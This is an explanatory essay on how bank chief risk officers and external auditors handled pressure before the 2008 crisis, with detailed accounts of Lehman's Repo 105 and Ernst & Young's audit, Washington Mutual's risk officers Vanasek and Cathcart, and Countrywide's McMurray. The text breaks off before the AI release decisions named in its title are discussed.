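# Bank Chief Risk Officers and External Auditors Before the 2008 Financial Crisis, and What Their Record Says About AI Release Decisions

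## What a bank's chief risk officer and its external auditor could and could not stop

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and spread to banks around the world that owned securities built from those loans. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the five big New York investment banks, collapsed in 2008, and governments rescued many other firms. Large banks had two professional checks on their own dealings. The chief risk officer (CRO) was the executive who ran the risk function, which measured risk, proposed limits and reported breaches. The external auditor, an outside accounting firm, gave an opinion on whether the bank's financial statements described it fairly. Both worked under revenue pressure, because the bank could lose business if they objected, and they could lose a job or a client. Comparing how they handled that pressure requires first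 knowing what each had the power to do.

### How the banks earned their money

From 2003 to 2007 banks made a great deal of money by turning loans into securities. A bank bought home loans from lenders, put thousands of them in a pool and sold investors claims on the monthly payments. These claims, called mortgage-backed securities, came in layers. Holders of the top layer were paid first, and holders of the bottom layer took the first losses. The lower layers were hard to sell, so banks combined those from many pools into a second security, the collateralized debt obligation or CDO. Rating agencies gave most of each CDO their highest grade, AAA, because they reasoned that home loans in different regions would not default at the same time.

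*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, says that everyone who kept the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) business running collected fees based on the dollar volume sold, and that the bankers' bonuses depended on those fees. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) says that banks charged $1 million to $8 million for a mortgage-backed security and $5 million to $10 million for a CDO.

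Leveraged loans were the other major source of fees. These are loans to companies with weak credit, often to pay for a buyout by a private equity firm. According to a 2008 report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, an arranging bank negotiated terms with the borrower, in many cases guaranteed them, and then looked for other lenders to take over most of the loan. When those lenders no longer wanted the loans in mid-2007, the arranging banks had to keep loans they had meant to pass on. Banks were also left holding parts of CDOs. The safest layer paid so little interest that few outsiders wanted it, and the Swiss bank UBS kept $50 billion of it on its own books, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission reported in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

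Such holdings were dangerous because of leverage, the use of borrowed money to own more than one's own capital could buy. A bank with $3 billion of equity (its owners' money) and $90 billion of assets has leverage of 30. If the assets gain 1 percent, its equity grows by 30 percent, and if they fall 3.3 percent, its equity is wiped out. Analysts often preferred net leverage, which leaves out certain assets, mostly secured lending, before dividing by equity. By either measure, the higher the ratio, the smaller the loss needed to wipe out the equity.

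Anyone who stopped a deal was certain to give up a fee that quarter, and would probably watch a competitor collect it, to avoid a loss that was years away and might never come. Deutsche Bank eventually lost $4.5 billion when the mortgage market fell, which at the Senate subcommittee's rates equals the fees on 450 to 900 CDOs, but nobody could have shown a trading desk that figure in 2005. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, later gave the banker's side in testimony that appears in *All In*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. He said that private equity firms were driving hard bargains and that no single bank could credibly leave leveraged lending on its own. Prince had an interest in believing this, though, and at least in the mortgage business, some of UBS's competitors did start to cut back in the third quarter of 2006.

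### The chief risk officer

The post of chief risk officer (CRO) was relatively new. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) found that 19 of the 25 largest commercial banking companies had a CRO at the end of 2006, while a decade earlier five had a firm-wide risk executive in the top ranks. None of the five big investment banks named a CRO at executive level in its early 2007 annual filing. The Journal of Accountancy's *Data Point* (2007) cites a Deloitte survey in which 84 percent of financial institutions had a CRO on staff. These counts cover different firms, and they probably also differ because some CROs were not among their firm's top executives.

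The chief risk officer's job varied a good deal from bank to bank. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School surveyed and interviewed senior risk officers at fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the crisis began. Some worked mostly on meeting new regulations, and one ran a department devoted chiefly to mathematical models. Eight had a real part in strategy. Four of them relied on long experience of what goes wrong in banking, and the other four relied on models that adjusted each business's profit for its risk. Mikes ranked the officers' involvement largely from their own accounts, so eight may be too high.

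CROs told American Banker that their job was to make sure the bank earned enough for the risk it took, and few thought it was to get rid of risk. Their main instrument was the risk limit, a ceiling that the bank sets for itself. A common kind caps "value at risk", the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred, according to a model built mostly on past prices. The executives who set a limit can also raise it, so it binds only if someone can enforce it. Some limits did bind at UBS, which repeatedly turned down requests for higher ones and refused to approve various leveraged deals. But UBS had no hard limit on the total size of its balance sheet until mid-2007, and a group risk committee had rejected a proposal for one that March.

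A CRO who answers to an executive with profit targets has to get every warning past that executive first. At the major US firms the CRO traditionally reported to the chief operating officer, the chief financial officer or the president, according to *Reporting for duty*, a trade-press article. Several firms, including Lehman, later moved the post directly under the chief executive. A Deloitte survey of institutions worldwide, summarised in American Banker's *The Age of Enterprise Risk Management*, found that in 2006 42 percent of CROs reported to the chief executive and 37 percent to the board. In Europe, only one of the 25 biggest banks gave its CRO a board seat in 2007, according to a study by the consultancy Nestor Advisors, reported in Compliance Week.

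In 2006, Bear Stearns paid its chief executive and two co-presidents more than ten times what it paid its chief risk officer (CRO), according to the US inquiry's findings as reported in InvestmentNews' *Crisis panel verdict*. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the economists Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) treat pay as a sign of a CRO's power inside the firm. They look at whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. Power matters, they argue, because traders earn bonuses on the risks they take, so a dispute between a trader and a risk officer easily turns into office politics, which the weaker party loses.

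Management could also fire the chief risk officer. Richard Syron, chief executive of Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored company that bought home loans from lenders, fired its longtime chief risk officer, David Andrukonis. Syron told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that one reason was Andrukonis's concern about looser lending standards, and conceded that Andrukonis had anticipated the market better than most. Andrukonis's successor never joined the senior management team.

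At some banks the CRO could halt a transaction, but at others the CRO could only advise against it, and outsiders could not tell from the title which power a CRO had. Kevin Blakely, a former CRO at the American bank KeyCorp, told American Banker that a chief executive could overrule or undercut the CRO. The trade-press article *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities* describes a later Economist Intelligence Unit survey in which 9 percent more respondents than at the start of the crisis said that their CRO could block specific transactions alone. So at least some CROs had lacked that power when the crisis began.

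### The external auditor

An auditor tests samples of a bank's records, examines its controls and questions its valuations, then signs an opinion once a year, with lighter reviews each quarter. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the audit committee of a listed US company has appointed the auditor, set its fee and overseen its work. The committee's members are directors with no management job, but the company still pays the fee. A large audit firm could survive losing one bank as a client, though the loss was a greater threat to the partner in charge of that bank's audit.

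Removing an auditor was more public than removing a CRO. A listed company that changed auditors had to announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing firm over accounting. A bank did not have to make a similar disclosure to investors when it dismissed its CRO.

Auditors also risked much more than CROs did by keeping quiet. The law required an auditor who found signs of an illegal act to make sure the audit committee knew. If the company then failed to deal with a serious case, the auditor had to report to the full board and, if the board did not pass the report on, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Investors could sue an audit firm over false accounts, although in many such suits they had to prove that the firm knew or was reckless. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002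 act created, wrote auditing standards, inspected firms and could discipline them. Auditors also remembered Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had collapsed in 2002.

An auditor gives an unqualified opinion if it finds the accounts fairly presented, a qualified opinion if it finds them fair except for some item, and an adverse opinion if it finds them not fair. An auditor who cannot reach a view disclaims an opinion. These judgments depend on whether errors are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think them important. Auditors often start from 5 percent of profit as a rough threshold, but a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. The auditor of a large listed company also gives an opinion on its financial controls and must report any material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go undetected.

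A going-concern warning is a separate statement that there is substantial doubt whether the company can survive the coming year. It can accompany an unqualified opinion, because accurate accounts may describe a failing company. Under the PCAOB's *AU Section 341*, the auditor first considered whether evidence from the ordinary audit, such as recurring losses or loan defaults, raised substantial doubt. If it did, the auditor obtained management's plans for survival and judged whether they could work. If doubt remained, the auditor added a paragraph to the report. The assessment looked no further than one year past the date of the accounts, and the standard barred conditional wording, so an auditor could not write that doubt would arise if lenders withdrew. The standard also stated that the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events". It therefore gave little warning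 about a bank that relied on short-term borrowing, which could look sound on the day the auditor signed and fail within weeks of its lenders losing confidence.

The auditor's main power was to refuse to sign. SEC staff guidance, which PwC's *4230.1 Going Concern Modifications [AS 2415]* reproduces, treats a qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinion over going-concern matters as failing the SEC's filing rules. A bank without acceptable audited accounts soon has trouble raising money. Because the consequences were so severe, an auditor could hardly refuse over a moderate disagreement and had to rely mostly on threatening to do so in private.

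### Two different questions

The CRO judged whether the bank should take a risk, while the auditor judged whether the accounts described the bank fairly. The Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020), a guide from the US audit profession, says auditors evaluate whether statements are "presented in conformity with US GAAP", the American accounting rules. A bank could put $50 billion into CDOs, value and disclose them properly, and earn an unqualified opinion even if the investment was a terrible idea. The auditor would have done the job, but a CRO who allowed the investment might not have. The two jobs overlapped mainly in valuation, since overvaluing an asset both hides a risk and misstates the accounts.

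A CRO could also speak up before the bank took a position, while the auditor mostly saw it once it was on the books. It is therefore fairer to compare how far each went within the job than how many deals each stopped. Resistance had four steps, which were noticing the problem, objecting, telling someone outside the management chain, and changing the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a bank has a $5 billion limit on unsold leveraged loans and already holds $4 billion. Its loan desk wants to guarantee another $3 billion for a buyout. The CRO notices that the bank would break its limit if investors stopped buying, and raises an objection with the head of the desk and the chief executive. The chief executive proposes raising the limit. The CRO takes the figures to the outside directors on the board's risk committee. They refuse to raise the limit, and the bank guarantees $1 billion instead of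 $3 billion.

Suppose a bank values a block of CDOs at $2 billion when similar ones have recently sold for a quarter less. The bank's yearly profit is $1.5 billion, so the $500 million gap is clearly material. The auditor notices it, tells the chief financial officer that the value is wrong, and tells the audit committee that the audit firm will not give an unqualified opinion on those figures. The bank writes the CDOs down before it publishes its accounts.

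The third step was much easier for the auditor, who routinely dealt with the audit committee, than for a CRO who reported to management and had to go over the boss's head. The fourth step depended on other people in both cases, and a CRO who took the first three steps and lost had still resisted.

### Pressure and mistaken belief

A checker can also fail without giving in to anyone. A CRO who sincerely thinks a position is safe will see no reason to object, however brave or well protected. UBS is the clearest example. It wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the people responsible for risk control had recognised the danger and ignored it. Internal reports stayed optimistic until mid-2007, citing AAA ratings, hedges (trades meant to offset losses) and a market in which the bank could supposedly sell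 at any time. In the second quarter of 2007 UBS was still adding to the position, and managers were considering asking for higher limits.

At Washington Mutual, the American mortgage lender that failed in 2008, the chief credit officer tried to enforce stricter lending, but sales staff resisted and prevailed. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the officer complained that an aggressive and often abusive sales force had "continuously thwarted" these attempts.

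Mistaken belief is a failure at the first of the four steps, and pressure usually shows at the second or third. The best evidence for telling them apart is what people wrote at the time, because after a crash everyone has a motive to claim either foresight or innocence. Even the UBS finding needs some care, since the regulator built on the bank's own inquiry, which did not set out to establish individual responsibility. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Senior managers at UBS were discussing the rapid growth of the balance sheet as early as 2005, but they trusted their risk controls to handle it. Because the bank was trying to catch up with its rivals, nobody had much reason to check whether that trust was justified.

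## How Lehman's auditor handled Repo 105

Ernst & Young was the external auditor of Lehman Brothers, and each of its annual opinions from 2001 to 2007 was unqualified. The firm's conduct is unusually well documented because of an accounting device that Lehman's staff called Repo 105. In 2008 the device took about $50 billion of assets off the balance sheet for a few days around the end of each quarter. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) gives the fullest account. A bankruptcy court had appointed Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate the collapse, and he had access to internal e-mails and to Lehman's staff, directors and auditors.

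### A loan booked as a sale

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan secured by bonds or other securities. A bank hands bonds to a lender, receives cash, and agrees to buy the bonds back a few days later for the same amount plus interest. To protect the lender in case the bonds lose value, the bank hands over bonds worth slightly more than the cash. In 2007 and 2008 the excess was typically about 2 percent for bonds that were easy to sell. Large banks do this every day and normally account for it as borrowing, which means the bonds stay on the balance sheet and the bank records a debt for the cash.

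In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash and promised to buy the bonds back within days. (A version for shares, Repo 108, used $108, and the totals below include both.) Almost everything else was the same as in an ordinary repo, including the contracts and most of the lenders, and Lehman still collected the interest on the bonds. Lehman usually offered the extra collateral without being asked, because an American accounting standard, SFAS 140, let a bank treat a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the bonds. A bank kept control if it held enough cash to buy replacements should the lender fail to return them, and cash worth 98 percent of the bonds was typically enough. Lehman held only about 95 percent, or $100 against $105 of bonds, so it reasoned that it had given up control and made a sale.

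The standard also required that the bonds be out of reach of Lehman's creditors if Lehman went bankrupt. In practice, the bank needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a "true sale". Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to give one. Linklaters, a London firm, gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's London subsidiary. The opinion did not mention American accounting rules. When Lehman's American companies wanted to use Repo 105, they first transferred their bonds to the London subsidiary, which did the deal.

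In a $100 Repo 105 transaction, Lehman removed $105 of bonds from its balance sheet and added $100 of cash, plus a $5 asset for its right to buy back bonds worth $105 for $100. It recorded no debt. Total assets did not change, so leverage did not either. Lehman then used the $100 to repay other short-term debt. This reduced assets and debts by $100 each and left equity unchanged, so leverage fell. After an ordinary repo, the same repayment would only have offset the new debt and returned the balance sheet to its original size. Seven to ten days later, after the quarter had ended, Lehman borrowed elsewhere, repaid the $100 with interest and put the bonds back on its books.

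### The effect on the published figures

At the end of its second quarter in May 2008, Lehman reported net assets of $327.8 billion and net leverage of 12.1, which implies equity of about $27 billion. It also had $50.4 billion of securities out in Repo 105 transactions. Adding them back brings net assets to $378.2 billion and net leverage to 13.9 by Valukas's calculation. A 7.2 percent loss on net assets would then have wiped out the equity, compared with 8.3 percent on the reported figures.

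| Quarter ending | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 1.8 |

These differences were very large by Lehman's own standard. After closing its books for a period, Lehman considered reopening them for any item that moved net leverage by 0.1 or more, and Ernst & Young had recorded that threshold in its papers for the 2007 audit. Repo 105 moved the ratio by 17 to 19 times that amount. Lehman therefore treated much smaller changes in the ratio as important, and its auditor knew this. However, the threshold was an internal rule for late corrections, so it does not determine what the law required Lehman to tell investors.

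Until early 2007, Lehman generally kept Repo 105 to $25 billion or less at the end of a quarter. Then investors and analysts began to press investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman needed to shrink its balance sheet, but it could sell many of its property holdings and leveraged loans only at a loss, and low sale prices would have cast doubt on the value of what it kept. Moving government bonds off the balance sheet for a week was easier. Lehman exceeded its internal $25 billion cap on Repo 105 by about $25 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

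Repo 105 cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo, so a need for cash does not explain why the bank used it. Staff e-mails support this. The head of one trading group, short of a quarter-end target, told a colleague, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president in June 2008, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on".

Lehman disclosed none of this. In the notes to its accounts, it said that it treated repos as financings, which was untrue of its Repo 105 transactions. In March 2008 its chief financial officer, Erin Callan, told analysts that Lehman was trying to be transparent about its balance sheet, but she did not mention Repo 105. The directors, the rating agencies and the regulators told Valukas that they had not known about it.

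### What Ernst & Young knew before June 2008

Lehman discussed the policy with its auditor, Ernst & Young, in 2001 before adopting it. William Schlich, the lead partner on the audit, told Valukas that his firm had never formally approved the policy but had become "comfortable" with it for the purpose of auditing the accounts. Schlich described the review as theoretical. The auditors considered whether Lehman had understood the accounting standard but did not test actual transactions against it. They also did not review the Linklaters opinion. Martin Kelly, who became Lehman's financial controller in December 2007, recalled discussing with them Lehman's inability to get such an opinion under American law.

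How much the auditors knew about the amounts is harder to establish. Schlich said that Ernst & Young had not known the totals for the first two quarters of 2008, and that its audit did not require it to look at the volume or timing of the transactions. But in August and November 2007 Lehman gave the auditors a document listing the ways it reduced its balance sheet. The document listed Repo 105 at $24.5 billion in November 2006 and $29.3 billion in February 2007. Those figures were already out of date, and Schlich did not know whether anyone had asked for newer ones.

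The auditors also had a more recent clue. In April 2008 one of them asked a colleague to confirm a first-quarter balance of $4.8 billion, the total of all the $5 assets, which were Lehman's claims to the extra collateral. Since the extra was at least 5 percent and often somewhat more, a balance of that size implied tens of billions of dollars of transactions. Nothing in Valukas's account suggests that anyone made this calculation.

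Auditing standards gave Ernst & Young a reason to examine Repo 105, because an auditor reviewing quarterly accounts had to ask management about significant transactions in the last several days of the quarter, when Lehman's use of Repo 105 rose. Up to this point, though, the failure looks more like mistaken belief than giving in to a client. Ernst & Young had settled the accounting question in 2001, when the amounts were smaller and few people worried about Lehman's leverage, and it did not revisit the question when both of those things changed.

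### Matthew Lee's warning

Matthew Lee was a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, responsible for its global balance sheet. On 16 May 2008 he sent senior managers a letter that contained six allegations but did not mention Repo 105. He alleged, among other things, that Lehman could not substantiate tens of billions of dollars of balances, that it did not value its illiquid assets realistically, and that some of its senior internal auditors were not qualified for their jobs.

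Lehman's internal audit department investigated the allegations with Ernst & Young's help. Thomas Cruikshank, who chaired the board's audit committee, said he had made clear that he wanted every allegation fully investigated, including any that Lee added later. On 5 June, a week before speaking to Lee, Schlich wrote to two colleagues that the letter was "on its face pretty ugly". He added that a lot of work remained, but he was confident the letter would not lead to any significant problem with the accounts.

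Schlich and another partner, Hillary Hansen, interviewed Lee on 12 June. Lee listed further concerns, and Hansen's handwritten notes record one of them as Lehman using Repo 105 to move $50 billion off the balance sheet and bring it back about five days later. Lee's figure was within half a billion dollars of the actual amount. Hansen had heard the term before but did not know what it meant, and recalled that Schlich explained it soon after the meeting. Schlich told Valukas that he did not remember Lee's remark or the conversation with Hansen, but he did not dispute the notes.

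The two partners then met Gerard Reilly, a Lehman finance executive, and Hansen raised the $50 billion. According to the auditors, Reilly knew nothing about it, and Hansen left with the impression that the figure was wrong. The auditors did not pursue it. But in March Reilly had sent members of Lehman's executive committee a paper giving the first-quarter total of $49.1 billion, and on 17 June he sent the new chief financial officer one giving $50.3 billion for the second quarter. Reilly died before he could give his side, and nobody took notes of the meeting, so it is impossible to know exactly what the auditors asked. They could easily have checked his answer, because a colleague had e-mailed Kelly a report with the precise total on 11 June, the day before they interviewed Lee.

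On 13 June Schlich took part in an update to the audit committee on the Lee investigation but did not mention Repo 105. On 8 July he went through the second-quarter accounts with the committee, raised no concerns, and said that Ernst & Young would issue a clean review report, which it did two days later. On 22 July the head of internal audit told the committee that the investigation had found no material issues. Ernst & Young attended that meeting and again did not mention Repo 105. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

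Cruikshank said afterwards that he would have expected to hear about the allegation, and Sir Christopher Gent, another director, said the amount warranted disclosure to the committee and further investigation. But Henry Kaufman, also on the board, did not think $50 billion of Repo 105 was significant, even if it moved net leverage by about two points. He would have wanted to know, though, if the transactions had been huge and fraudulent.

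Lehman dismissed Lee within weeks of the letter and described this as part of a wider round of job cuts. Ernst & Young's partners could not lose their jobs so easily, but the firm had a valuable client to keep. New York's attorney general later said that Lehman had paid the firm more than $150 million in fees between 2001 and 2008, or almost $20 million a year. Valukas argued that the firm had been negligent, which he could do without proving that the fees had influenced anyone, and the link between the fees and the firm's silence remains an inference.

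The timing probably mattered too. Lehman was raising $6 billion of new equity that June, and it replaced its president and its chief financial officer on the day Lee spoke to the auditors. If Ernst & Young had publicly questioned the accounts that week, lenders might well have fled. Telling the audit committee privately was much less dangerous, and auditing standards required it if there was evidence of fraud by senior managers. The committee had asked to hear what Lee told the auditors, and they only had to pass it on, even if they were not sure he was right.

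### The case for Ernst & Young

Valukas concluded that there were "colorable" claims of malpractice against Ernst & Young, meaning there was enough evidence for a court to take them seriously, but he did not find the firm liable. He saw too little evidence for the more serious claim that the firm had helped Lehman's officers breach their duties.

Ernst & Young's main defence was that the accounting followed the rules. In a statement reported in Accountancy Age's *E&Y "negligent" in Lehman audits, report claims*, the firm said that its last audit covered the year to November 2007, and that it had found those accounts fairly presented under American accounting principles. Lee's warning came later, when the firm was doing only the lighter quarterly reviews. Nobody has shown that Repo 105 broke the accounting standard. Valukas deliberately left the question open, because American courts had held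 that accounts can obey every individual rule and still mislead. That standard seems fair for the company that published the accounts, but it is harder to apply to an auditor, who has to decide when a permitted treatment becomes misleading. Still, the rules do not excuse the note that described Lehman's repos as financings, since the auditors knew about a policy that treated some of them as sales.

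The firm also argued that the accounts showed a highly leveraged company in a risky business. This argument has some merit. At the end of November 2007, a loss of 6.2 percent on net assets would have wiped out Lehman's equity according to the published ratio, and 5.6 percent according to the adjusted one. An investor who was comfortable with the first figure might also have accepted the second. The reported fall in leverage was also largely real. Between November 2007 and May 2008, reported net leverage fell by 4.0 and adjusted net leverage by 3.9, because Repo 105 lowered the reported ratio by a similar amount each quarter. Investors could therefore see that Lehman was reducing its leverage, but they underestimated how much it still had. The level mattered because analysts compared Lehman with its rivals, and Lehman's own staff believed by then that no other large firm was using such transactions.

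In 2014, an arbitration panel found no basis for Lehman's malpractice claim against Ernst & Young, according to Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015). The finding carries considerable weight because malpractice was the claim Valukas had thought worth bringing. But the panel was judging a complaint by Lehman, whose own managers had designed and used Repo 105. Investors, who had not known about Repo 105, had a different complaint.

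Ernst & Young argued in the investors' suit that an audit opinion is a statement of belief, so the firm could be liable only if it had not believed its opinion or had known that the opinion lacked a reasonable basis, according to ABI's *Ernst & Young Presses for Quick Win in Lehman Suit*. In October 2013 the firm agreed to pay the investors $99 million while denying liability, according to Firstpost's *EY denies liabilities for Lehman, but will pay investors $99 mn*. Lehman's former directors and officers and the banks that had sold its securities had already settled for $516 million, according to the investors' lawyers at BLB&G.

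In April 2015, Ernst & Young paid another $10 million to settle the New York attorney general's lawsuit, again without admitting wrongdoing. Mortgage Solutions' *Ernst & Young fined $10m over Lehman audits* (2015) calls this the first successful action by a law enforcement authority over Lehman's bankruptcy. The two payments totaled $109 million, less than the firm had earned from Lehman since 2001. The settlements are weak evidence of fault, because companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

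### How far the auditor resisted

Ernst & Young only partly completed the first of the four steps, noticing the problem. It knew about the policy for seven years and had some of the figures, but a Lehman employee had to tell it how large the transactions had become. It did not take the second step, objecting, because it only asked one executive one question and accepted the answer. It did not take the third step either, although its auditors met the audit committee three times in the six weeks after they heard Lee's allegation. Nor was it responsible for the fourth, changing the decision. Lehman did plan to cut Repo 105 to $25 billion in the third quarter of 2008, but because of McDade, who had asked the executive committee for a cap in March, well before Lee spoke to the auditors.

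Lee went further than they did. He noticed the problem and told people outside the management chain. He and Kelly both worked in finance, not in the risk function. Kelly warned two successive chief financial officers that Repo 105 could damage Lehman's reputation if it became public. Lehman's chief risk officer at the time was Christopher O'Meara, a former chief financial officer. A 2006 presentation named him as one of the two people who set the caps on Repo 105, but he told Valukas he did not remember being involved. In May 2008, the month of Lee's letter, a colleague e-mailed O'Meara that Citigroup and JPMorgan probably did not use such transactions.

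## What official inquiries found about risk officers at other banks

Several risk officers at other banks told investigators that management had ignored their warnings. The fullest record concerns Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle savings bank that had grown into the sixth largest bank in the United States. James Vanasek and then Ronald Cathcart ran its risk function, and both testified to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in April 2010.

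### Vanasek at Washington Mutual

Vanasek became WaMu's chief credit officer in 1999 and its first chief risk officer in 2004. By then he thought that house prices had risen much faster than incomes could support, and that WaMu was making too many exceptions to its lending rules. He said so in a memo to the bank's mortgage underwriters and appraisers on 2 September 2004, about two years before prices stopped climbing. He wrote that if the economy stalled, the weak credit scores, the large loans relative to house values and the exceptions would "come back to haunt us". The memo appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

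Vanasek (2010), in *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, recalled that he also objected in front of his colleagues. At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive rallied an audience of thousands with WaMu's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes". Vanasek spoke next and told them that it needed to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No". The same year he personally asked Kerry Killinger, the chairman and chief executive, to have WaMu take out a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal disowning practices such as lending subprime borrowers the entire price of a home. He never got a response to the proposal, which he admitted would make the bank lose market share and some of its loan officers.

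In March 2005 Killinger wrote to Vanasek that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market and that its behaviour "typically signifies a bubble". Vanasek replied that he could not agree more. But Killinger kept pushing forward the "Higher Risk Lending Strategy" that WaMu had adopted two months earlier. The strategy was attractive because subprime loans were more profitable to sell. By the bank's own figures, in 2005 it made a profit of 1.5 percent when it sold a subprime loan, compared with 0.19 percent on a fixed-rate loan, or $3,000 instead of $380 on a loan of $200,000. Credit officers had told the board that losses would probably lag by several years, and WaMu planned to sell many of the loans before then.

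Vanasek tried to cap the share of subprime and other high-risk loans. He suspended lending on homes the buyer did not plan to live in, and he tried to limit "stated income" loans, for which the bank did not verify the borrower's income. He doubted that any of this did much good without support from top management. Managers in the mortgage business encouraged exceptions to the rules, and loan officers threatened to leave for Countrywide, a rival lender, if WaMu turned down their loan applications. By the end of 2007, half of WaMu's subprime loans and 90 percent of its home equity loans were stated income loans.

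Vanasek also lost an argument with the bank's external auditor. He wanted a large loan-loss reserve, an amount a bank deducts from its profits to cover loans that will go bad. According to Vanasek, the auditor made him cut a $1.8 billion reserve by $500 million by warning that WaMu could otherwise lose its audit certification. The accounting profession and the SEC wanted reserves to reflect recent losses, so that investors could see what a bank was earning. WaMu's recent losses were tiny, because borrowers in trouble could still sell their homes for more than they owed. If his account is right, the auditor's strongest threat led WaMu to report higher profits and hold a smaller reserve. The auditor may well have applied the rules correctly, but a CRO's idea of prudence could conflict with an auditor's idea of fair accounts, and in that case the auditor had more power.

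The evidence also suggests that Vanasek did not follow up every problem he saw. In August 2005 he received figures he had requested on two top-selling loan officers in the Los Angeles area. Of the loans that staff had referred for investigation, 58 percent of one officer's and 83 percent of the other's had confirmed fraud. These loans already looked suspicious, so the rates for all of the two officers' loans were probably lower, but Vanasek agreed at the Senate hearing that the figures were "eye popping". The head of the home loans division heard about the fraud in November, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that management then acted on it. Both loan officers went on winning company awards. Vanasek retired that December, and nobody told his successor about the investigation.

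Colleagues had nicknamed Vanasek "Dr. Doom", but nothing in his statement suggests that anyone forced him out. He had noticed the problem early and objected repeatedly, mostly to other WaMu employees. The bank's lending had already changed by the time he objected most strongly. Subprime loans, home equity loans and option ARMs rose from 19 percent of the home loans that WaMu made or bought in 2003 to 55 percent in 2004. Option ARMs are adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt.

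### Cathcart at Washington Mutual

Cathcart took over in December 2005 after more than twenty years in risk management at Canadian and American banks. According to *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010), the department he inherited was isolated from the rest of the business. He placed risk managers in each of the four business units, capped lending in California and tightened the criteria for subprime loans. He also sent the board and senior management many reports about weak controls, especially at Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime lender.

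However, Cathcart could not make Long Beach follow its own rules. His department designed the controls, and the business units were responsible for carrying them out. Cathcart recalled in an interview for Duke University (2022) that the directors wanted Long Beach to grow but were unimpressed by how its loans performed. Regulators asked the board every year to fix Long Beach, but the efforts that followed were not enough.

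When losses mounted in late 2007, executives began leaving Cathcart out of meetings about the bank's response. They stopped sending him board papers in advance and dropped him from board meeting agendas, which management controlled. He testified that by January 2008 he was "fully isolated" (KPBS, 2010). Cathcart feared that neither the directors nor the regulators were seeing current loss estimates, so he took his concerns to the board and to the Office of Thrift Supervision, WaMu's main regulator. In February he asked to meet a director and said that senior management had made it impossible for him to do his job. Killinger fired him within weeks. WaMu failed that September. Cathcart later headed enterprise risk supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for five years, according to Duke University's *Ron Cathcart*.

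Cathcart therefore took the first three steps of resistance, including the one that usually does a CRO the most harm. But he took the third step late, when the loans were already on the books or in investors' hands, and he had apparently recommended delaying an earlier safeguard after seeing how much revenue it would cost. In October 2006 federal regulators told banks to check whether borrowers could afford the full interest rate on an adjustable loan, since many banks were checking only the low introductory rate. A WaMu analyst estimated that applying this to all of the bank's loans would cut volume by 33 percent. WaMu's chief risk officer wrote back that the estimate "argues in favor of holding off on implementation until required to act". The subcommittee identified the writer only by title, but Cathcart, by his own account, held the post from December 2005 to April 2008. The regulator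 gave banks more than six months to comply, and in the meantime WaMu made billions of dollars of loans under the old test.

WaMu's chief executive disputed that he had ignored his risk officers. Killinger (2010), in *Written Statement of Kerry K. Killinger*, said he had publicly warned about housing since 2005 and had postponed much of the higher-risk strategy. He pointed out that WaMu cut its first-mortgage lending by 74 percent between 2003 and 2007, and that its option ARM lending fell from $63.3 billion in 2005 to $23.9 billion in 2007. The subcommittee rejected this defence. It cited Killinger's June 2006 memo to the board, which called for a larger market share in option ARMs, home equity and subprime loans. It also found that higher-risk products still made up 55 percent of WaMu's home loans in 2006 and 47 percent in 2007.

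Both sets of figures can be right, because WaMu was making fewer loans but a large share of them were still risky. The cause of the decline is less clear. Cathcart attributed the fall in subprime lending partly to his tighter controls, Killinger attributed it to his own caution, and WaMu's president, Steve Rotella, also claimed credit. The subcommittee thought the main causes were rising defaults and the disappearance of buyers. Cathcart's controls probably had some effect in 2006, when buyers for subprime loans were still plentiful, but nobody has measured it.

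### McMurray at Countrywide

Countrywide, the lender that WaMu's loan officers threatened to join, had a risk officer with similar worries. John McMurray, whom the SEC describes as chief credit risk officer, objected to what Countrywide called its "supermarket" strategy of matching any loan a competitor offered, even if the loan broke Countrywide's own guidelines. If one rival was lax about checking incomes, for example, and another accepted borrowers with very poor credit, a lender that matched both would offer a riskier range of loans than either. According to the SEC, McMurray warned that the strategy had reduced the guidelines to a "composite of the riskiest products".

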